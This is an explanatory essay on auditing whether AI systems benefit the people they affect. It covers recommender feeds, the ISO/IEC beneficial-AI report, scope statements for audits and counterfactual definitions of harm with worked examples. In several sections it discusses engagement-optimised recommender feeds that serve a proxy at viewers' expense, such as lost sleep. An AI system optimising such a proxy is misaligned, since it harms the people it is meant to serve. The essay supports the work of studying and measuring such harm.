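# Auditing whether AI systems benefit the people they affect

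## What an audit of benefit asks, and why tests for bugs and security do not answer it

A benefit audit examines whether an AI system in use leaves the people it affects better or worse off than a stated alternative would. Companies, regulators and researchers already check AI systems for accuracy, security, bias and compliance with the law, but a system can pass all of those checks without benefiting its users.

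An app that plays short videos could be well engineered and still harm its viewers. The software that picks each viewer's next clip might never crash, be broken into or leak viewing history. It might also predict very accurately which clip a viewer will tap, as its engineers intended. Yet its viewers might sleep less and see their friends less often than they would without the app, and at the end of the month wish they had the hours back. Good engineering alone therefore cannot rule out this kind of harm, and finding out whether any real app causes it requires measurement.

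The app is a recommender feed, a list of items that software selects and orders for each user. A chronological feed instead shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Engineers often tune recommender feeds to raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, time spent and return visits. Engagement then serves as a proxy, a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one that matters. It is an attractive proxy because a server records each tap immediately but has no record of a viewer's regret at the end of the month.

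An engineer would check whether this app meets its specification, and it does. A security tester would check whether an attacker could steal data or take control, and would find no way in. A lawyer would check whether the app breaks the law or treats some groups worse than others, but it may well break no law and treat all groups equally badly. None of these checks would show whether the app does good.

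In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) makes a related distinction between building a system right and building the right system. In one of his cases, a woman could not get a job because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and put that person's alleged offence in her file. The employer, the applicant and the company holding the data would all have gained from a correct record, so fixing the bug would have fixed the problem. His other case is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that scraped billions of photographs from social media without consent. More accurate face matching would not have satisfied its critics. Greater accuracy would not solve the video app's problem either, and might make it worse, since better predictions could keep its viewers up even later.

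Fairness tests are the easiest to mistake for tests of benefit. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair in another sense, because a given score carried the same risk in every group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show how two analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has settled the criterion. Both criteria compare one group of defendants with another, so settling the dispute would not have shown whether the tool did anyone any good. That would require comparing what happened to defendants with what would have happened to them if the court had no score.

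### What AI auditors already look at

An audit, in the broadest sense, is an independent examination that ends in an opinion. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that auditors work systematically, from evidence, and usually against standards set beforehand. Such standards are hard to find for benefit. Accountants can check a company's books against accounting rules, and factory inspectors have a safety code, but an auditor of a feed has no comparable standard for judging whether people's time on it was well spent.

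Mökander traces AI auditing to three older practices, two of which bear directly on benefit. Safety auditors learned long ago that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors, not from broken parts, so a component can work as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident. Social scientists use "audit study" to mean a kind of field experiment. In the best-known example, from 2004, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés, varying the names on otherwise similar applications. Applications with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

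A randomised trial follows the same logic as that experiment. It assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. For the video app, researchers would randomly assign each viewer to either the recommender feed or a chronological one, then compare the two groups' sleep a month later. Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch for hours may have been sleeping badly already.

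Most audits of algorithms borrow the résumé design. The auditor feeds in inputs, records the outputs, and infers how the system works. Outsiders can do this without the company's permission, and it has revealed a great deal, for instance that programs for classifying faces by gender were much less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But these audits don't measure how the outputs affect the lives of the people who see them.

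Several authors have tried to classify existing audits. Mökander separates technical, legal and ethical audits by the standard the auditor applies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) distinguishes bias audits, regulatory inspections, risk assessments before launch and evaluations of a system's effects on its subjects after launch. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists five kinds, including conformity assessments (the checks against legal requirements that the EU's AI Act demands for high-risk systems) and sociotechnical audits (which also cover the people and institutions around the software). Vadlamani and colleagues use six categories from NIST, the US standards institute. The table applies these six categories, plus the benefit audit, to the video app.

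| Kind of audit | What the auditor checks | Likely finding on the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether the system still performs as intended after release | Accurate predictions |
| Operational | Data pipelines, logging, uptime | No crashes |
| Safety and security | Resistance to misuse and attack | No break-in, no leak |
| Compliance | Laws, regulations, company policies | No violation |
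| Human–AI interaction | How users understand, trust and respond to outputs | Viewers watch what the app offers |
| Large-scale impact | Unintended harms and systemic risks across populations | Lost sleep, if the auditor thinks to look |
| Benefit | People's outcomes against a stated alternative | Viewers worse off |

Large-scale impact audits are the closest to a benefit audit, but Vadlamani and colleagues list only harmful effects under that heading. They also acknowledge that human–AI interaction has no good benchmarks and that it is unclear where evaluators should start.

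The most detailed recent proposal for auditing the leading AI companies is similar. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Three of their four risk categories are misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that arise between people and AI systems without misuse or malfunction, such as addiction, emotional dependence and help with self-harm. The video app falls into this category, which existing rules cover worst. When Brundage and colleagues compared their list with current laws, company policies and the EU's code of practice, they found that all of them fully covered information security. Emergent social phenomena were missing from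 California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and only partly covered in company policies and the EU code.

They also leave some slow effects out of their own design, such as the loss of skills among people who hand their analysis to AI, though they do not oppose auditing such effects. Their subject throughout is risk. Even a complete register of an assistant's risks would not include the illness it helped someone catch early, and without a record of such benefits nobody can say whether people should want the assistant.

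### ISO/IEC TR 21221:2025

In September 2025, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards bodies, published *Beneficial AI systems* (TR 21221:2025), a 25-page technical report. Its single premise is that stakeholders perceive an AI system as beneficial when it works as designed and is trustworthy, and when people apply it purposefully and responsibly to create lasting net positive value. On this account, working as designed is necessary but not sufficient.

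Value, in the simplest version, is benefit minus cost. ISO/IEC admits at once that the subtraction often cannot be done, because the two sides come in different units. Its example is an AI system that preserves a nearly lost language: how should anyone set the cultural gain against the bill for development, storage and tutoring? It therefore replaces the single number with a set of components:

- functional: new capabilities, or better performance of existing tasks
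- personal: physical and psychological health, including relations with family and friends
- societal: governance and social order
- cultural: languages, customs, arts
- intellectual: knowledge and skills
- economic: revenue, lower costs, new products
- environmental: protection of the environment
- social: cohesion, equity, less discrimination

This checklist is useful mainly because it keeps an auditor from treating a gain in one row as a gain in all of them. The video app scores well on the economic row, at least for its owner, and badly on the personal one. ISO/IEC also distinguishes between people who make a system, people who use it, and people who are only affected by it, and expects the three groups to judge it differently.

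It is weaker as a method for finding out whether a system does good. The purpose stated in its introduction is to articulate the benefits of AI, partly to prevent an "unjustified negative societal attitude" towards the technology. The consequence is visible in one of its worked cases, in which an AI system scans wind turbine blades for defects. Inspectors then need to look at less than 20% of each blade and can process four or five blades a day instead of one. This is a proper comparison with a stated alternative, but the same entry also lists longer product life and a lower probability of harm to the community, with no figures for either.

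ISO/IEC uses "responsible application" to mean using a system as its makers intended. It names three causes of harm: malicious design, tampering, and irresponsible use of a well-meant design. If someone is harmed by watching the video app every night, as its makers hoped they would, none of these causes applies.

The larger difficulty is that the document covers benefits as stakeholders perceive them. The viewer knows better than anyone whether she is tired, but she is much less able to tell whether the app made her tired, because she can't observe how the same month would have gone without it. The company's marketing may also have influenced her opinion of the app, as may the app itself if months of viewing have changed what she wants. Some of the people affected, such as the friends she sees less often, may never think about the app at all. An auditor should therefore ask people how they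 are, but determine the cause by comparing how people fare with and without the app.

### Where the question came from

The study of algorithms from outside grew quickly after a 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, and focused mostly on discrimination. Concern about whether feeds were good for people came largely from elsewhere, including from researchers concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values of the people it is supposed to serve. In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the feeds of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were alignment failures already in wide use. Companies optimised these feeds for clicks and time spent, which Vendrov and Nixon thought were only weakly related to what users care about.

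Their estimate of the stakes shows how little evidence was available. They put time on the big platforms at about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year, and assumed that a better-aligned feed would make that time 1% better, which implied a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. The hours had some basis in company figures, but the 1% was a guess, and Vendrov wrote beside the results that he had very low confidence in them. After a commenter pressed the point, an October 2021 note conceded that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative".

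The most important objection for auditing came from an engineer on Netflix's recommender, who posted as TedSanders. He did not know what it would mean for his system to be aligned, because nobody had said how to measure alignment, and without a measure he could not tell whether work on it was making progress. He was certain that people preferred Netflix's recommendations to a random selection. He did not think asking users would help much, because they say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If recommending the documentaries made more users cancel, he could not see how to interpret that result. He also argued that Netflix depends on subscriptions, so it has reason to give people what they will pay for.

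That last argument has some force for a service with a monthly bill but much less for a free app that sells advertising, and even a renewed subscription does not prove that the subscriber is better off. Another commenter replied that they had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they took up more time than intended, and proposed a minimal standard that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. This standard compares a feed with no feed, whereas the earlier argument compared it with a random list. A feed can easily be better than a random list and still be worse than no feed, so part of the disagreement over whether feeds were "already aligned" was about which comparison to make.

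Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* records a September 2020 workshop where 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others discussed how recommenders choose content and what goals they should have. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at what companies had done. Typically a company noticed a problem such as clickbait, had people label examples, trained a classifier on the labels and adjusted the ranking. The process lacked a final check on outcomes. Facebook had changed several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", a stand-in for well-being, but no information on outcomes had been published by the time Stray and colleagues wrote. They pointed to well-being surveys already used in public policy, which combine reports of feelings, reports of activities and official statistics. *Building Human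 Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by a group that ranged from recommender specialists to psychologists and lawyers, went further and set out how social science's measurement methods apply to feeds. The engineer's question can therefore be answered in principle, but the answer requires data about people that a viewing log does not contain.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor first sets the scope by writing down what the system can do, in which setting, to whom and over what period, much as the makers of a self-driving car state the roads and weather it can handle. For the video app, the auditor decides, among other things, whether to include thirteen-year-olds and the friends, and whether a month is long enough.

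Next the auditor defines benefit and harm by listing outcomes and choosing a baseline. The baseline is the alternative against which the auditor counts gains and losses, such as no app, last year's version, or a chronological feed. Mökander uses the word differently, for the standard an auditor applies. The auditor has to choose the baseline before seeing the results, because otherwise anyone who dislikes the results can change it.

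Next, before a release or trial, the auditor writes down how the system will probably affect those outcomes and by how much. This forecast shows where to look for effects, and it is more useful than an explanation given after the results are known because it can turn out wrong.

The auditor then measures the benefit to real people against the baseline, using a randomised trial where the company or the law allows one and weaker methods otherwise.

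The auditor reaches a verdict last. An average improvement may hide severe harm to a few viewers, and a gain in pleasure may come with a loss of sleep, so the auditor has to explain how they weighed the benefits against the harms and how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The auditor also has to say what would make the verdict expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding, which could happen soon for a feed whose engineers keep adjusting the ranking.

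## Defining what the system acts on

A benefit audit begins by stating what the system acts on. The statement should be specific enough that two auditors would study the same thing. "The effects of the video app" is too vague, because one auditor might examine the software that ranks the clips while another examines how teenagers use the app in bed.

The auditor has to decide whether to examine the model, the product, or the product together with its users. In a video app, the model takes a viewer's history and a pool of clips and returns a score for each clip. The product adds features such as autoplay and notifications. The same model might keep people up late in an app that starts the next clip automatically and do little harm in one that stops after ten clips. An audit of the model alone therefore can't show whether anyone benefits.

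A benefit audit should cover how people use a product as well as the product itself, because they may use it in unexpected ways. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In one study, judges rarely used a tool for predicting reoffending, so an audit of its scores revealed almost nothing about what happened to defendants. In the other, caseworkers followed a child welfare tool selectively, which offset some of its racial bias, so audits of the tool alone had overstated that bias.

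### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles have the most developed method for writing down a scope. They specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this wording from the industry standard SAE J3016. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. ASAM, an automotive standards association, gives the examples of a motorway system that drives only on four-lane divided roads in dry weather, and a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, which it would be pointless to test on a motorway.

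The domain determines what the manufacturer has to prove. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", using simulation, closed tracks and real-world driving across the whole domain. Guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. A developer who cannot demonstrate safety within the domain may have to narrow it.

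Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the idea to AI in general. She objected that most algorithm audits test a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. This makes the risks of a general-purpose model intractable, she argued, because it has so many applications. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving "vehicles" in general.

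Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the organisation's assets. Assessors pick one application and work through combinations of these categories. They enter each hazard in a table with its trigger, potential effects, proposed mitigation, and a risk index based on probability and severity. One entry concerns a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data represented some groups poorly. A model with several intended uses needs a separate assessment for each.

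Khlaaf's approach suits a benefit audit partly because she wants assessors to look for harm from systems that meet their specification, such as the video app. She also lists some people who never use the system, including those whose data it processes. But her table contains only hazards, so an auditor who uses her categories has to add the possible benefits.

### Declaring the limits of one deployment

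Two proposals from September 2026 produce more detailed documents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. It lists 52 candidate uses in finance, from mortgage origination to margin calls. A bank picks the one that fits and adds the customers, data, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The bank then records how much the agent does without a person, which of twelve classes of action it may and may not take, and what controls contain it.

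The Agent Reliability Profile applies to a deployment, meaning a particular version of a model, with particular tools and permissions and an accountable owner, at a particular time. In one example, an agent sorts alerts about possible money laundering. It may read transaction histories and recommend what to do with a case, but it may not close the case, freeze an account or contact the customer. This agent's profile covers two patterns of suspicious behaviour and explicitly leaves out others, including terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially.

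Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, ask evaluators to declare an operating environment and an operational envelope before testing. The operating environment contains the assumptions about who uses the system and how, and the operational envelope is the range of behaviour the evaluators will accept there. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises the public during a measles outbreak. The evaluators declare that its users are not medical staff and may or may not follow its advice, and that diagnosis and other diseases are out of scope. The envelope starts from the requirement that answers must not increase transmission. The evaluators break this requirement down into criteria they can check against a single answer, such as whether the chatbot asks about vaccination when it does not know the user's status. They end with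 an evaluation record that links each requirement to its criteria, the test prompts, the chatbot's answers and an expert's judgements.

These documents describe what a system does much more precisely than what happens afterwards. The measles chatbot could meet every criterion and still have no effect on the outbreak if its users ignored it.

### Actions and effects

A feed only selects, orders and plays videos. Hsu and colleagues grade actions mainly by how hard they are to undo, and on their scale a feed does little more than read, compute and recommend, which are among the mildest classes. They list recommendations as fully reversible. That describes the action fairly, since a viewer can swipe past any clip, but a viewer who stays up watching can't recover the lost sleep.

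The difference matters less for a car, which does most of its harm on the road within seconds of the action that caused it. A feed's effects may appear in a classroom the next morning, in an argument about vaccines months later, or in a creator's decision to film pranks instead of piano lessons. An auditor who looked only at what happens inside the app would miss these effects.

The auditor needs an account of how an action could lead to such an effect. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, call this a linking mechanism and look for such mechanisms before choosing metrics. Their process, context specification, begins with the people involved, the system's purpose, the constraints on its use, and the relevant documents, logs and rules. To produce a Context Brief, evaluators ask those people what matters to them, turn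 the answers into measurable concepts, and work out how the system might affect each one.

Their example is an invented rail operator that uses AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about candidates. The managers' question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework becomes a question about productivity. One linking mechanism is that recruiters under time pressure may accept the top of the ranking, and another is that the chatbot's summary may shape their view of a candidate. The brief therefore includes questions about how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the summary or the application first, which a test of the ranking model could not answer.

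Chains of effects can go on indefinitely. A video feed, for example, might affect teenagers' clothes or the price of ring lights. A workable rule is to include an effect if the auditor can describe each step leading to it and name an observation that would count against it. The auditor should list any serious candidates they drop and give the reasons.

### Watching people use the system

Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date. Harvey and colleagues rely more on observation. Their contextual audit starts with one application of a system. The auditors watch people use it, interview them, and read the documentation and research behind its design. Before any quantitative testing, they complete a matrix of five questions: what the system captures and infers, how it does so, how people established the correct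 answers, what assumptions those answers contain, and how the assumptions could cause harm in this use.

Researchers studied a motion capture system at New York University, which infers the position of a person's skeleton from markers on a bodysuit. They trained with the staff for a day and then spent two weeks running experiments with 24 participants. They found that staff trusted the measurements as long as the figure on the screen looked right, and recalibrated when it went "wonky". The researchers had to be there to learn that the staff did not check the measurements by another method.

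Observing people as they use the video app might reveal a nine-year-old on her mother's account, whom the company's records list as a forty-year-old woman. It might also reveal uses that the makers never planned. Harvey and colleagues mention Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor sold as a video game controller. It soon became the basis for home rehabilitation systems, so an audit limited to games would have missed the patients who used them.

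### A scope statement for a short-video feed

The table is a complete scope statement for the hypothetical video app. The pathways in it are hypotheses for the audit to test.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Thing audited | The recommender feed, with autoplay and notifications, as people in the United Kingdom use it |
| Version | The version running on the first day, plus a log of every later change |
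| What it can do | Choose and order videos and adverts for each viewer, start the next one automatically, send notifications that invite viewers back |
| What it cannot do | Make or edit videos, write messages, spend a viewer's money |
| Setting | Phones and tablets, in any place and at any hour |
| Users | Viewers aged 13 and over, and younger children who watch on someone else's account |
| Creators | Anyone who posted a video in the year before the audit or posts one during it |
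| Bystanders | Viewers' families, friends and classmates, and people who appear in other people's videos |
| Period | One month for sleep and use of time, six months for friendships and beliefs, one year for what creators make |
| Possible harms, with pathways | Autoplay and late notifications lengthen night sessions and cut sleep; repeated selection of one point of view shifts beliefs; large audiences for pranks lead creators to make more of them |
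| Possible benefits, with pathways | Viewers find videos that teach or amuse them; friends have something to talk about; unknown creators find an audience |
| Left out, with reasons | Search and private messages, because the feed does not choose their contents; national elections, because an audit of this size could not detect an effect |
| What ends its validity | A new ranking objective, a major new feature, or a launch to a different age group |

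The statement includes the younger children and the friends because the app affects them, even if its makers didn't intend it to. The three periods reflect how quickly each effect could appear. A month is long enough to detect lost sleep but probably too short for creators to notice which of their videos do well and change what they film. Including friends and creators makes measurement harder, because one viewer's feed can affect another person's results. The statement also needs a baseline, which the auditor chooses in the next step.

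### The same statement for a general-purpose assistant

If an auditor filled in this table for a general-purpose chat assistant, the entries would be accurate but too broad to help decide whom to study or what to measure. The assistant can produce text on any subject and, with the right tools, send emails or change files. The setting is anywhere with an internet connection, and the users could be anyone. The bystanders include everyone who receives an email, a diagnosis or a school report that the assistant helped to write. The possible effects include those on health, learning, income and friendship.

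An assistant may help one person debug a program and another through a bereavement, and the two uses have no task in common. Automated driving is different, even at level 5, the highest level of automation. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives level 5 an "unlimited" domain, but the car still has only one task, and a careful human driver is a sensible comparison on any road.

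Hsu and colleagues faced a smaller version of the problem with platforms on which bank employees build their own agents. They concluded that one profile for a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything", and they suggest certifying a ceiling on what any agent built there can do, such as which data it can reach. The maker of an assistant could make a similar promise, for instance that the assistant will never make a payment without permission. But this would limit only the assistant's actions, and Hsu and colleagues note that such a ceiling does not show whether an agent's work is any good.

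One remedy is to audit one use at a time, as Khlaaf recommends. "Help with mathematics homework for 14-year-olds in English schools, over one school year" is a good scope because it is clear whom to study and which outcomes to measure. But this approach would require many audits. Hsu and colleagues' 52 uses cover finance alone, and each would need separate audits for different customers, levels of data sensitivity, consequences of failure and jurisdictions. Auditing 52 uses for three groups of customers in ten countries would take 1,560 audits. A list drawn up in advance would also miss any use that nobody had anticipated.

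Sampling real use avoids the need for a list and shows how common each use is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates why frequency matters with a classifier that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose pictures are 90% cats measures 94% accuracy, while one whose pictures are 90% dogs measures 86%. Accuracy on random photographs of cats and dogs in Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, would be 90.7%. The testers could have reached this figure by reweighting their results. An assistant's average benefit depends on its mix of uses in the same way.

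A random sample of conversations can miss rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes disastrously wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such conversation about nine times out of ten. Sampling by conversation also over-represents heavy users, and the mix of conversations changes as people find new uses. Reading people's conversations raises privacy problems.

The two remedies work better together. The auditor can sample conversations to find out what people use the assistant for, audit the most common uses separately, and add rare ones where severe harm is plausible. If the audited uses make up 70% of conversations, the auditor should report that figure with the verdict and make no claim about the rest. This approach would still miss effects that build up across uses. A student who consults the assistant about her essays, her code and her break-up might gradually stop trusting her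 own judgement, and separate audits of homework help and relationship advice could both miss it. To detect such effects, the auditor would have to sample people instead of conversations and follow everything each person uses the assistant for.

### When the developer draws the line

A developer could use any of these methods to leave the harm out of the audit. The company behind the video app might propose auditing only adult viewers, during the day, for one week. The audit would then miss the teenagers awake at two in the morning, even if every measurement were accurate.

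Hollek and colleagues' measure of coverage shows how complete such an audit could look. They divide the total weight of the criteria that evaluators tested by the total weight of all criteria in the envelope, and a criterion weighs more if failing it would do more damage. Suppose the measles chatbot's criterion on vaccination status has a weight of 3 and two lesser criteria have a weight of 1 each. Evaluators who test only the two lesser criteria achieve coverage of 2/5, or 40%. If the developer had left vaccination status out of the envelope, the same tests would have given 2/2, or 100%.

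An independent tester gives little protection if the developer has decided what to test. Hollek and colleagues warn against comparing coverage between different envelopes, require an expert to judge whether the criteria fit the problem, and want evaluators in formal audits to be separate from the developer. However, their procedure gives the final sign-off on the envelope to the organisation's own experts, who in the measles example come from the company building the chatbot. Similarly, at the highest level of assurance in Hsu and colleagues' framework, an independent assessor runs the tests, but the bank still wrote the claim being tested.

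Car makers have less to gain from narrowing the scope, because the limits apply to the car as well as to the test. If a manufacturer leaves snow out of the domain, it has to build a car that recognises snow and stops driving. A video company that leaves night-time use out of its audit can still run its feed all night. The most effective way to guard against such narrowing is therefore to make exclusions binding where possible. If the audit leaves out children, the company should keep children off the app. Failing that, the verdict should state prominently that nobody has examined the app's effects on them. Hsu and colleagues apply a version of this rule to agents, under which a claim that an agent is reliable lapses if the agent operates outside the declared limits.

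Evidence of actual use is a second guard. A bank's policy may require a person to approve every important action by an agent, but if the logs show people approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than the policy implies. An auditor of the video app could likewise compare the proposed scope with the viewing logs. If a third of all viewing happened after 11 p.m., a daytime audit would miss it. Hsu and colleagues accept that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and they leave it to pilot projects to test whether their countermeasures are sufficient.

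A narrow scope may also be honest, since an auditor with three months and a small budget can't follow creators for a year. To help readers tell an honest limit from an evasive one, the auditor can collect the complaints that parents, doctors, creators and former employees already make about the app, then check that each is either in the scope or on the list of exclusions with a reason.

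## Defining benefit and harm against a baseline

The scope statement for the video app lists lost sleep as a possible harm. A viewer loses sleep to the app only if she sleeps less than she would have without it. If she has insomnia and would have lain awake until two anyway, the app has not reduced her sleep, even if she is tired in the morning.

Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Some philosophers instead define harm as causing something bad in itself, such as pain, disease or death. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that this definition does not easily cover harm to people who lose something but are still well off. A thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot has surely harmed the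 winner, even though she is still rich.

Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action, which serves as the baseline in a benefit audit. The analyst can specify any alternative as the default, such as a placebo or the usual treatment, so "had it not happened" does not have to mean that nothing was done.

### From a definition to a formula

Utility is a number for how well things go for a person, and what should go into that number is a separate problem. Richens and colleagues define harm and benefit as follows:

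harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the baseline − actual utility)

benefit = expected value of max(0, actual utility − utility under the baseline)

For example, one viewer sleeps six hours with the app and would have slept seven without it. If an hour of sleep is worth one unit of utility, her harm is 1 and her benefit is 0. Another viewer falls asleep an hour earlier because the app plays him videos of rain, so his benefit is 1 and his harm is 0. Replacing negative differences with zero keeps his gain from cancelling her loss. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular person, so the analyst averages over the possibilities using a model of how the action causes the outcome.

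For each person, either harm or benefit is zero and the other is the size of the change. It follows that, across a population:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility with the system − expected utility under the baseline

Two systems can have the same net effect but do very different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

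In a group of 100 patients, 50 would die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 of the 100, and if it is equally likely to work on everyone, 30 of those 60 would otherwise have died. It has no effect on the other 40, so 20 of them die. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected benefit is 0.3 per patient and the expected harm is 0.

Of 100 patients, treatment 2 cures 80, 40 of whom would have died untreated, and kills 20, 10 of whom would have recovered untreated. Its expected benefit is therefore 0.4 and its expected harm is 0.1. Both treatments leave 80 patients alive and have a net effect of 0.3. But according to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

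Sometimes a slightly lower average outcome comes with much less harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four hypothetical patients who each receive either surgery or medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the rate of harm to a quarter. Richens and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model based on trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. A dose lower than the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect on symptoms by only 2%.

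### When something else would have done the same damage

The counterfactual account has difficulty when a person would have suffered the same loss for another reason. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Bradley in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace the concept.

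Beckers and colleagues try to repair the baseline definition of harm with a two-part test. The outcome must be worse than a default utility, a reference level that the analyst sets, often by what the person could reasonably expect. The action must also have caused this outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they imagine a different action while holding some of the other facts as they actually were. Batman had already died of a heart attack, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

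The heart attack problem could also arise for the video app. Suppose a viewer watches it until two in the morning but would have stayed up just as late with a rival app. Compared with a world in which she still has the rival, the app did her no harm. An auditor of the rival could clear it for the same reason, so both companies would pass even if she would sleep well with neither app. Beckers and colleagues' test lets the auditor hold fixed the fact that she did not open the rival. Without the app she would then have slept, so the app harmed her, provided that the default utility is that of a normal night's sleep.

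Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer by measuring what they call direct harm, which leaves out the app's effect on her use of the rival. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no rule for which effects to leave out, so an analyst could tailor the result.

The two accounts also disagree about how much harm each treatment does. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) sets the default utility at a cure and compares each option with all the others. Treatment 2 then harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 leaves 20% to die, and treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients (0.2 × 0.8). On Richens and colleagues' account, treatment 2 harms 10% and treatment 1 harms none.

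Richens and colleagues reply that when one drug works less well than another, we normally call it less beneficial, and call it harmful only if patients would do better without it. They also think that Beckers and colleagues' causal test finds harm too easily. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. The soldier dies either way, because one enemy sharpshooter will kill him if the officer tries and another will kill him if the officer does not. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by this test the officer harmed him.

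Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the baseline, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is true, but such a hospital also benefits nobody, and the analyst can choose another baseline. For example, when guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor does nothing, Richens and colleagues use treatment 1 as the baseline and find that the doctor did harm.

The counterfactual account is more practical for a benefit audit. A trial can compare thousands of people with and without an app, whereas the causal test requires a detailed explanation of what happened to each person, which is easier to establish in a lawsuit over a single viewer. The auditor can account for the rival app by adding a comparison in which the viewer has neither app.

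### Why a trial only bounds the share of people harmed

A randomised trial puts each person in one group, so it shows the distribution of outcomes with the system and without it. The net effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, which the trial can estimate. The share of people harmed depends on how each person's outcome with the system compares with their outcome without it, and the trial observes only one of these outcomes for each person.

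Large trials of treatment 1 and treatment 2 would both find that 50% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients die. A treatment harms a patient who dies with it but would have survived without it. Since 20% of treated patients die, each treatment harms at most 20% of patients. It might harm nobody, because all the patients who died might have died anyway. The share harmed is therefore between 0 and 20%, and adding more patients to the trials would not narrow that range. The true share is 0 for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2, but the trial results would not reveal this difference.

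The general rule for outcomes that are either good or bad is:

max(0, G₀ − G₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(G₀, 1 − G₁)

Here G₀ is the share of people with a good outcome under the baseline, and G₁ is the share with a good outcome under the system. If 70% of viewers sleep well with a chronological feed and 65% with the recommender feed, the net effect is a loss of five percentage points. The recommender feed worsens the sleep of at least 5% of viewers and at most 35%. The share whose sleep it improves is five points smaller, so it lies between 0% and 30%.

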